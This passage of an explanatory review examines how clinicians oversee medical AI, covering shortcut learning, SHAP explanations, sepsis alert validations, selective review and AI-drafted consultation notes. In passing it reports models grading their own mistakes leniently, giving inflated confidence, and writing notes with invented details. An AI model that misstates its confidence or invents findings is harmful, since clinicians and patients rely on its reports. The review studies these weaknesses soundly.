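The researchers' remedy, MirageCheck, tests the model's answer with a narrower question. Suppose the model reports a mass in the left lung. The software has the model answer again without seeing its first answer, and the model now reports the mass in the right lung. The software then starts a new session and requests only the side the mass is on. It keeps the original answer only if this new observation supports it.

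| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 84% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% |

The figures for right answers follow from the averages that Jin and colleagues publish. If these rates held for a model that got 80 of 100 answers right, MirageCheck would catch about seven more errors than an ordinary self-check but would also reject about 18 more right answers, which a clinician would have to sort out. The six models were small, and larger ones may be better at checking themselves.

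Checking with a different model should help, since models grade their own mistakes most leniently. But agreement between models is weak evidence that their reasons are sound. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap is hard to interpret, because a single model's cited concepts overlapped just as little when it answered the same question repeatedly.

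### What a clinician can catch in one case

A clinician can catch a failure in a single case if the explanation contains something she can compare with the patient. For example, she can see that a heat map highlights a ruler, or that a written explanation describes a fever the patient never had. She also has to understand what the mistake implies. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of an X-ray, and the clinicians mostly did not benefit from them. Other failures can't be caught this way because the explanation looks normal.

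| Failure | Can a clinician see it in one case? | Test across many cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a marker, ruler or drain | Sometimes, if the map is faithful | Move or remove the object and compare the scores |
| The model uses sharpness, contrast or scanner texture | No | Test on films from other hospitals and scanners |
| The written reasons include a false finding | Yes, by checking the scan or record | Count false statements in a sample of explanations |
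| The written reasons omit what changed the answer | No | Run the same cases with and without the suspected influence |

Testing at another hospital is essential, but it doesn't find every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. To detect this, developers have to compare results within groups of patients, such as among men and among women.

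Even when heat maps reveal a shortcut, they may not reveal the diagnoses it causes the model to miss. In an invented example, 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and 80 of them already have a chest drain. The model detects 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the 20 without a drain, so its overall detection rate is a respectable 84%. A careful radiologist may notice that the heat maps keep highlighting drains, but she gets no heat map for the 12 untreated patients the model misses. The hospital would find the problem by calculating separate detection rates for patients with and without drains.

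## Explanations for models built on patient records

A model built on patient records uses named inputs, such as age, heart rate and albumin, so a doctor can compare each item in an explanation with the chart. If the display lists an albumin of 1.9 and the laboratory reported 3.9, she can spot the mistake in seconds.

The prediction itself is harder to check than a finding on an X-ray. Suppose the software gives a 30% chance that within 12 hours a patient will develop sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The doctor has nothing to look at, because the sepsis hasn't happened yet. If she gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, she may still not know whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked.

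### How asthma came to look protective

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each input. But the researchers had also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

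The rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die of pneumonia matched the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. But using the rule to decide whom to admit was dangerous. In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% describes the records correctly, but a hospital that relied on it for admissions would send home patients who need intensive care.

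The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

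Ordinary testing would probably have missed this error. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model scored better for predicting that they would survive. Testing at a second hospital exposes many shortcuts in imaging models, but it would not have helped here if the second hospital treated asthmatic patients the same way. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

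### Rudin's argument, and how far the asthma case supports it

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) cites her for the view that high-stakes fields such as medicine should use only interpretable models. The reasoning is that a post-hoc explanation is a simpler account of the model, and where the two differ, a clinician who checks the explanation is not checking how the model produced its output. If they never differed, the hospital could use the simpler account as its model.

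The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues tested this with a type of model called a GA2M:

g(predicted risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting score, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of inputs. The function g converts the risk to a scale on which the effects add up. The age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and 10 pairs, so a person can inspect all 56 parts.

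On these data, the readable model, a GA2M, was at least as accurate as the opaque models. Its AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the better of two opaque models and 0.843 for logistic regression. For predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with the best opaque model at about 0.78. The comparison dates from 2015 and did not include a modern neural network, so it does not establish that readable models are always as accurate as opaque ones.

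The new model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, but the researchers could remove or redraw the asthma curve. They found the same pattern for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they couldn't confirm this from the curves, so someone who knew how the hospitals worked had to find out.

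This is good evidence for letting developers read a model before a hospital uses it. It is weaker evidence for showing doctors the reasons for a score at the bedside, because the people who caught the error were studying patterns across thousands of patients. A ward doctor looking at one patient's score might be surprised to read that asthma had lowered it, but she might also assume that this reflected a real pattern she didn't know about. She also can't be expected to audit the model herself, since reading its 56 parts at five seconds each would take almost five minutes.

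The researchers found the problem in a readable model and inferred that the more accurate opaque one had it too. Their reasoning also suggests that a hospital could compromise by training a readable model on the same data to look for such patterns, then using the opaque one. That would catch the asthma error but not a pattern that only the opaque model had learned, which was the researchers' original concern.

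Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. The pneumonia model used X-ray findings, including lung collapse and fluid around the lung, but these had already been read from the film before they were entered. If a neural network supplied those findings, somebody would still have to check the network. The retinal model that scores small patches and the melanoma model that looks for recognized signs are partial solutions, because each still relies on a network to judge the patches or signs.

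### What a SHAP score shows

A hospital with an opaque model can still list the factors behind each prediction, usually with SHAP. Suppose a sepsis model uses only two inputs, whether the patient's lactate is high and whether anyone has ordered a blood culture. Lactate is a substance that often builds up in the blood in severe illness, and a culture tests the blood for bacteria. These are invented figures for one patient who has both:

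| What the model knows | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 4% |
| High lactate | 10% |
| Culture ordered | 14% |
| High lactate and culture ordered | 30% |

The credit each input gets depends on which is added first. If lactate is first, it adds 6 points (from 4% to 10%) and the culture adds 20. If the culture is first, it adds 10 points and lactate adds 16. SHAP averages the two orders, so lactate gets 11 points and the culture gets 15. These 26 points plus the starting 4% make 30%.

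With more inputs, the rule is the same:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs that come before input *i*, and v is the average prediction when the model is given only the inputs in brackets. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so the software has to use shortcuts or a sample of them.

The SHAP contributions add up exactly to the score whether or not the patient has sepsis. According to Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, lactate also depends on how well the liver clears it and on stress responses. A patient with a failing liver and no sepsis could therefore have the same laboratory value and get the same 11 points. SHAP also does not predict what would happen if someone changed an input. Cancelling the culture, for example, would lower the score without helping the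 patient. The participant at the HIV clinic who wanted to act on the share of risk assigned to homelessness was assuming that homelessness caused that share, which may not be true.

The 15 points for the culture are also a problem because a doctor orders a blood culture when she already suspects a serious infection. If the hospital sends an alert at 20%, this patient triggers one only because of that order, and a colleague who sees the alert may mistake it for independent evidence of infection. The explanation helps a reader who knows how to interpret it, because it shows that half the evidence is the doctor's own suspicion.

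Tests that nobody ordered can carry the same kind of information. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a zero for blood urea, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The display "blood urea: lowers risk" would describe the model accurately, but a doctor would mistake it for a laboratory result.

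SHAP can also mislead when inputs rise and fall together. Creatinine and blood urea, for example, both increase when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model uses creatinine but not blood urea, and SHAP gives creatinine 12 points and heart rate 8. If the developers add blood urea, which in these patients always moves with creatinine, SHAP may give each of the two 6 points. Heart rate would then head the list, although the kidneys matter as much as before. A doctor could also count creatinine and urea as separate pieces of evidence. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing inputs with values from other patients, which creates combinations such as failing kidneys with normal urea. The training data may include no such patients, so the model's predictions for them mean little.

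A simple test of faithfulness won't find these faults. Bergomi and colleagues report that SHAP agreed with their model in all 50 cases they used. But SHAP scores add up to the model's prediction by design, so this agreement doesn't show whether the scores divide the prediction sensibly among the inputs.

### Sepsis alerts on the ward

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

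About one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis, and in most of those, staff had already given antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalizations. If staff took five minutes to check each flagged patient once, they would spend more than three hours to find each of these patients. Reading a list of contributing factors for another 30 seconds per flagged patient would add about 19 minutes to that total.

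Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but they objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

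Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Many small decision trees added together |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
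| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The first version was the kind of model that the pneumonia researchers had preferred because they could read it. The second is much harder to read, but it did better at every site. This doesn't refute Rudin, because each health system had also tuned the new version on its own past patients. But readability evidently did not prevent a flaw in the first version, which used antibiotics as an input and so partly reported what doctors already suspected.

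According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. Hospitals can also choose other products. Azamfirei and colleagues describe one, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized. It uses 22 measurements and had an AUC of 0.81 in external validation, but AUC doesn't measure whether patients were treated sooner or lived longer.

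With the new version, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before then.

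It is less clear how much of the new score comes from staff suspicion. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the score's inputs include drugs given, procedures and nurses' assessments. Reassuringly, the AUC in the 2026 validation fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, they counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted both could therefore help create the sepsis case it was credited with predicting. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, but the old version had been sending alerts until then, so this doesn't rule the problem out.

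Neither validation tested whether showing the contributing factors changed how staff responded to alerts. The best-known result on responses is from a different system, TREWS. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, which Azamfirei and colleagues summarize, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Response times were not randomized, so the patients or wards may have differed in other ways. The result also concerns how quickly clinicians responded, not the reasons displayed with the alert.

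Rahman and colleagues interviewed intensive-care staff, who thought explanations mattered most when a system was new and less once they had learned how reliable it was. These were opinions about a prototype, but if they are right, a trial in the first few weeks of use would overstate the lasting effect of explanations.

### What clinicians do with the reasons

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked during simulated cases with a mannequin as the patient. In each scenario, the doctors examined a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation and four explanations, including similar patients from the training data and a chart of the most important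 inputs. The doctors could then keep or change their doses. Some of the recommendations were deliberately made extremely unsafe.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe (962 fixations) than when it was safe (704), but almost all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations help doctors reject bad advice, doctors should study them more closely when the advice looks bad. Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was also did not match how much they had looked at it.

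The study had too few participants to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. The doctors also had little reason to study them, because the explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of a scenario and so could not reveal an unsafe dose. Doctors could recognize one from their own knowledge of normal doses, which is how supporters of giving only a prediction expect checking to work. The study tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis.

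*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, the copilot for nephrology and obstetrics, and measured how long doctors took to assess patients. AICare shows how much each input contributed to a patient's predicted risk, plots that risk over time, and adds a written summary from a language model. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain summary of the record. The researchers had usable recordings for 12 of the clinicians.

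| | Plain summary | AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case, all 12 clinicians | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 0.774 |
| Nine senior clinicians | 114 seconds | 132 seconds | 0.263 |
| Three junior clinicians | 111 seconds | 75 seconds | 0.130 |

The junior clinicians took about 32% less time, but with three people that could easily be chance. Behavior differed more clearly. Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors, and compared the patient's history with the current findings about four times as often. The researchers interpret this as senior clinicians testing the software's logic while juniors used the software to organize their thinking.

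The accuracy results are consistent with juniors having saved time by checking less. Among the eight nephrology clinicians whose accuracy the researchers analyzed, seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% with AICare, while juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and with only three juniors and five cases each, the fall amounts to two more wrong answers.

Clinicians also reported less mental effort with AICare (41.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 47.5) and more confidence, although their accuracy had not clearly improved. None of these results isolates the effect of the explanations, because the plain summary came without a prediction. The graphs alone could have made the records easier to read.

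The named inputs did help some clinicians catch mistakes. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed a digestive disease as a risk factor, when the record showed that the patient didn't have one. Another distrusted the model because it gave weight to a kidney marker that she thought irrelevant in that context, though this objection rested on her judgment rather than on an error she could confirm in the chart. A third clinician said that seeing unfamiliar factors had broadened her thinking.

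Bergomi and colleagues found less sign that clinicians resisted wrong predictions. They asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to review a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Each clinician saw ten real cases, five of which the model got wrong, with three kinds of explanation for every case. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted all five correct ones, they must have accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones.

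The figure probably exaggerates how easily the clinicians were misled. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and many of those cases seem to have been borderline. The five correct predictions also came first, which gave the clinicians time to start trusting the model. Because everyone saw explanations, the study can't show whether clinicians would have agreed less often if they had seen only the predictions. The more experienced clinicians tended to agree more often, the opposite of what the AICare study would suggest, but both samples are too small to show which clinicians check best.

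The clinicians' ratings of the explanations fit poorly with Rudin's position. They preferred SHAP, a post-hoc method, and gave the lowest ratings for clarity and usefulness to the study's one interpretable model, a Bayesian network, which represents the inputs and the outcome as a web of linked probabilities. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked often skipped the network. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each decision tree, and each clinician still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

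## Ways to reduce checking without explaining the diagnosis

A hospital can also reduce the work of checking by sending clinicians fewer diagnoses. Under selective review, it accepts some of the AI's diagnoses unchecked and sends the rest to a clinician for a full check. Other designs assign a clinician to every case but change what she looks at, or when.

### A confidence threshold

The simplest form of selective review uses the model's confidence. In an invented example, a hospital accepts every diagnosis in which the model is at least 95% confident and sends the rest to clinicians. Out of 1,000 cases, 600 pass this threshold, with an average confidence of 98%. The other 400 average 80%. If the model is well calibrated, 12 of the 600 accepted diagnoses and 80 of the other 400 are wrong. Clinicians spend 60 seconds on each case they check and catch half of the errors in those cases.

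The hospital then shares the model with a second hospital that has different scanners and patients. The model is just as confident there, but only 90% of the accepted diagnoses and 70% of the others are right.

| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 600 accepted diagnoses | 12 | 60 |
| Errors among the other 400 | 80 | 120 |
| Errors missed if clinicians check all 1,000 | 46 | 90 |
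| Errors missed if clinicians check only the 400 | 52 | 120 |
| Time saved by checking only the 400 | 10 hours | 10 hours |

At the original hospital, selective review saves ten hours and misses six more errors than a full review. This is a much better trade-off than the persuasive explanation in the earlier 1,000-case example, which saved 2.8 hours but led to ten more missed errors. At the new hospital, selective review saves the same ten hours but misses 30 more errors.

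The new hospital might not notice. Its clinicians would override 60 diagnoses instead of 40, which is a warning sign, but nobody would review the 600 accepted diagnoses, and the patients who received them would bear the risk. To find the problem, the hospital has to check a random sample of accepted diagnoses. A thorough check of 100 would find about ten errors instead of two.

The hospital could then raise the threshold, but no threshold is safe unless the model's confidence is still higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones.

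### Testing which diagnoses are safe to accept

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found some cases where selective review worked and others where no threshold was safe. They used a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. In most of the experiments, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis.

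The model's stated confidence worked poorly as a threshold for accepting diagnoses. In one set of cases, it gave more than 60% of its diagnoses a confidence of 1.0 or 0.95, so a hospital that wanted to accept the top half would have had to choose among ties. The researchers instead had the same model rate whether the history, examination and test results were sufficient to support a diagnosis, without showing it the diagnosis or the reasoning. The rating has five levels, worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the model gives a 60% probability to the top level, 30% to the next and 10% to the middle one, the score is 0.6 + 0.225 + 0.05, or 0.875. The software also corrects for any level the model favors when given no case.

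The researchers then accepted the half of the cases with the highest scores:

| Cases | AI right, all cases | AI right, accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions (551 cases) | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599 cases) | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Nine groups of specialties (274 cases) | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records (181 cases) | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, same patients without imaging reports | 79.0% | 84.6% |

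For the common acute conditions, only three of the model's 88 errors were in the accepted half. For the mixed specialties, almost half of the accepted diagnoses were wrong. Two larger models did better (81% and 86%), but even when the researchers accepted only the top 20% of cases, neither reached the 95% target.

A wrong diagnosis can still score highly because the score measures whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether the model interpreted it correctly. One patient's ultrasound showed gallstones and fluid around the gallbladder, and the correct diagnosis was acute cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder). The model diagnosed biliary colic, a milder condition, but the case scored 0.853, which put it in the accepted half. The model was right in the other four runs of the consultation, so comparing several runs would have corrected the mistake. Repetition did not help when the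 records lacked a crucial scan or the disease was beyond the model's ability.

Qiu and colleagues propose that each hospital test the system on 120 to 300 of its own cases before using it. The hospital would allow automatic acceptance only if the test gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses will be right. Under the formula they use, a system with 150 accepted test cases passes with three errors but fails with four, even though 97.3% of the diagnoses would then be right. If the system fails this test, the hospital tries accepting diagnoses on which five runs agree, and if that fails too, clinicians check everything. In 200 simulated tests on the mixed-specialty cases, the rule never allowed automatic acceptance, even with the target lowered to 90%.

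This is a sensible way to catch the failure at the new hospital in the invented example. But under the 95% target, up to one in 20 accepted diagnoses can still be wrong, so whoever sets the target decides how much risk patients carry. Each hospital also has to run its own test, because the researchers warn that a threshold from one hospital can't simply be used at another, and repeat it, because its patients may change.

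The study doesn't show how much time a hospital would save, because no clinicians took part. The remaining cases would be hard to check. Among the common acute conditions, the AI was wrong in about 31% of the cases sent for review. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis from the reviewing clinician by default, so that it doesn't influence the review. The clinician would then have to make the diagnosis from scratch. If that took twice as long as checking the AI's answer, reviewing half of the cases would take as long as checking the AI's answer in all of them.

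### Learning when to hand over a case

A confidence threshold doesn't depend on how accurate the clinician is. In learned deferral, developers train the system on clinicians' past answers as well as the correct diagnoses, so that it hands over a case when a clinician is more likely to be right than the AI. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right about a faint lung nodule, and clinicians get such nodules right 60% of the time. A 95% threshold would send the case to a clinician, but a system with learned deferral would keep it. The same system might hand over a fracture on which the AI is 96% accurate and clinicians are 99% accurate, even though 96% is above the threshold.

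In the glaucoma experiment by Gomez and colleagues, the AI was far more accurate than the optometrists, so sending them the cases it was unsure about could have made the results worse.

Learned deferral leaves a different set of cases unchecked, including some that the AI has a substantial chance of getting wrong. It also depends on clinicians performing like those in the training data. If the data came from senior radiologists and a junior doctor is on duty, the system will send her cases that the AI would diagnose more accurately.

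Choosing the right cases is also harder in practice than in experiments where researchers already know the diagnoses, such as the one that withheld harmful predictions from clinicians. A working system has to select cases without knowing the diagnoses, so its benefit would probably be smaller.

### Mammograms read once instead of twice

The best evidence for selective review comes from breast screening. Many screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, and selective review removes the second radiologist but keeps the first. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, double reading in Germany requires radiologists to interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, despite a shortage of radiologists in screening programs.

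The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need two readers. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

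| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%.

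That saving came from routing examinations to one reader or two, not from explaining the AI's diagnosis. If one examination in ten gets the top score and is read twice, 1,000 examinations need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. This 45% cut accounts for the whole saving, even if each reading took as long as before.

However, the radiologists saw the risk score for every examination, and on those that scored 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. These marks are a simple explanation, because they show where the software found something. The trade publication ITN (2025) quotes the researchers as wanting this information to create "a beneficial bias". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and overlook fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The marks may therefore have helped radiologists find more cancers. The trial can't show how much, because no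 group had the routing without the marks.

Interval cancers are the best test of whether dropping the second reader was safe. These are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031), although it appeared only for invasive cancers, not for those still confined to where they started.

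The program gives up a second opinion on most examinations. The risk is that a woman's cancer scores 9 or lower and her only radiologist overlooks it. This probably happened to some women in the trial, but the interval-cancer figures suggest that cancers found with the AI's help at least roughly made up for those missed.

MASAI is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because it followed real patients for long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. But it doesn't support accepting an AI's reading without a radiologist, since at least one radiologist read every examination. The same routing also wouldn't save work in a program where one radiologist already reads each mammogram.

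### Labeled images in place of reasons

Another design leaves every diagnosis to a clinician but gives her confirmed cases to compare with the patient's. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed to show the same condition. If the AI diagnosed a pneumothorax, the physician saw four confirmed cases of pneumothorax and judged whether the patient's X-ray looked like them.

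The software retrieves these images because they have the same label. They aren't meant to show how the model reached its answer, although they look like an explanation based on examples. The physician therefore has to check whether the labels are right and the resemblance is real, but not whether the images reflect the model's reasoning.

The researchers tested the method with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each kind of help, choosing from 14 possible answers. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on only two-thirds of them.

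| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with a saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with labeled images | 69% | 27% |

The advantage of the labeled images is small and uncertain. Each of these percentages has a margin of error of at least 12 points. The paper's figure of 70% for "overall" accuracy covers only the films the AI got right. Over all the films, physicians' accuracy would average about 55% with the labeled images, 52% with either the saliency map or the diagnosis alone, and 38% without AI.

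Solomon and colleagues report larger differences in some groups. When the AI was right, radiologists were about 65% accurate with the labeled images, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the saliency map. Other physicians were only marginally more accurate with the labeled images than with the map. When physicians had little confidence in their answers, they were right about 30% of the time with the labeled images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the map. Labeled images may therefore help most when physicians are unsure and most need a way to check. But 25 radiologists read only three films each with each kind of help, for 75 readings per kind, and the low-confidence results come from only some of the readings.

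The labeled images did not help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Physicians were about as accurate with wrong AI advice as with no advice, and the researchers suggest this is because they fell back on their own expertise. A likelier reason is that the films the AI got wrong were hard. Physicians got only 24% of them right unaided, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

Another weakness of the design is that when the AI is wrong, all four images show the wrong disease. The physician has to notice that the patient's film doesn't match, and she has no examples of the right diagnosis to compare it with. Adding images of the most likely alternative would make the comparison fairer but give her more to look at. The experiment did not measure time, so it is unclear whether the four images reduced or added to the work of checking. The physician is still responsible for the whole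 check, as she would be with a prediction alone.

### Reviewing the AI's consultation afterward

A physician could save more time if the AI also took the patient's history. Google researchers tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Their system, g-AMIE, interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or medical advice. It then writes a note with the history, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

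The researchers used 60 invented scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same rules. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because the earlier study had a different setup. Physicians also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than notes written by people, probably because g-AMIE's were longer. In interviews, the physicians said that reviewing and editing took significant effort.

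According to an automated rating, the AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. The overseeing physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

But their checking did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Independent physicians judged that the edits made g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses better in only about four of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. They also judged that the message to the patient had not been edited appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Some edits did help, by correcting invented details or adding urgent referrals, and the edits tended to improve the follow-up plans. When an AI's output is already accurate, there are also more opportunities for an edit to make it worse than to make it better, as Vedadi and colleagues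 acknowledge.

The notes included reasons for the AI's diagnoses, but physicians sometimes deleted these to make a note shorter. The transcript was probably more useful than the reasons for checking a diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Its reasoning made sense given the note, so a physician could find the mistake only by reading what the patient had said in the transcript.

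Even the transcript contains only the answers to questions that the AI asked. The AI covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians did. A good doctor wouldn't ask about all of them, but the overseeing physician can't tell from the transcript what the patient would have said about the rest. She is still accountable for the diagnosis, even though she no longer checks the history by taking it herself.

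The simulation leaves out much that would matter in a clinic. The actors followed scripts, nobody could examine a patient, and no real patient's health depended on the result. The physicians had no training in this kind of review and might do better with practice, or worse with a long queue of notes at the end of a day. The study is good evidence that such a review is workable, but not that it catches enough errors for the arrangement to be safe.

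### Whether clinicians would lose skill or vigilance

All of these designs may make clinicians worse at checking, because they see only selected cases or always see the AI's work first. The concern is strongest for trainees. A junior radiologist learns what a normal film looks like by reading many of them, and selective review removes mostly normal films from her workload. If the number of readings falls by 44% and the staff stays the same, a radiologist who used to read 10,000 mammograms a year reads 5,600.

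This could weaken the check that the designs depend on. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That gap suggests that a hospital can't replace an experienced radiologist with someone who has had little practice, though it doesn't prove that an experienced radiologist would get worse with less practice.

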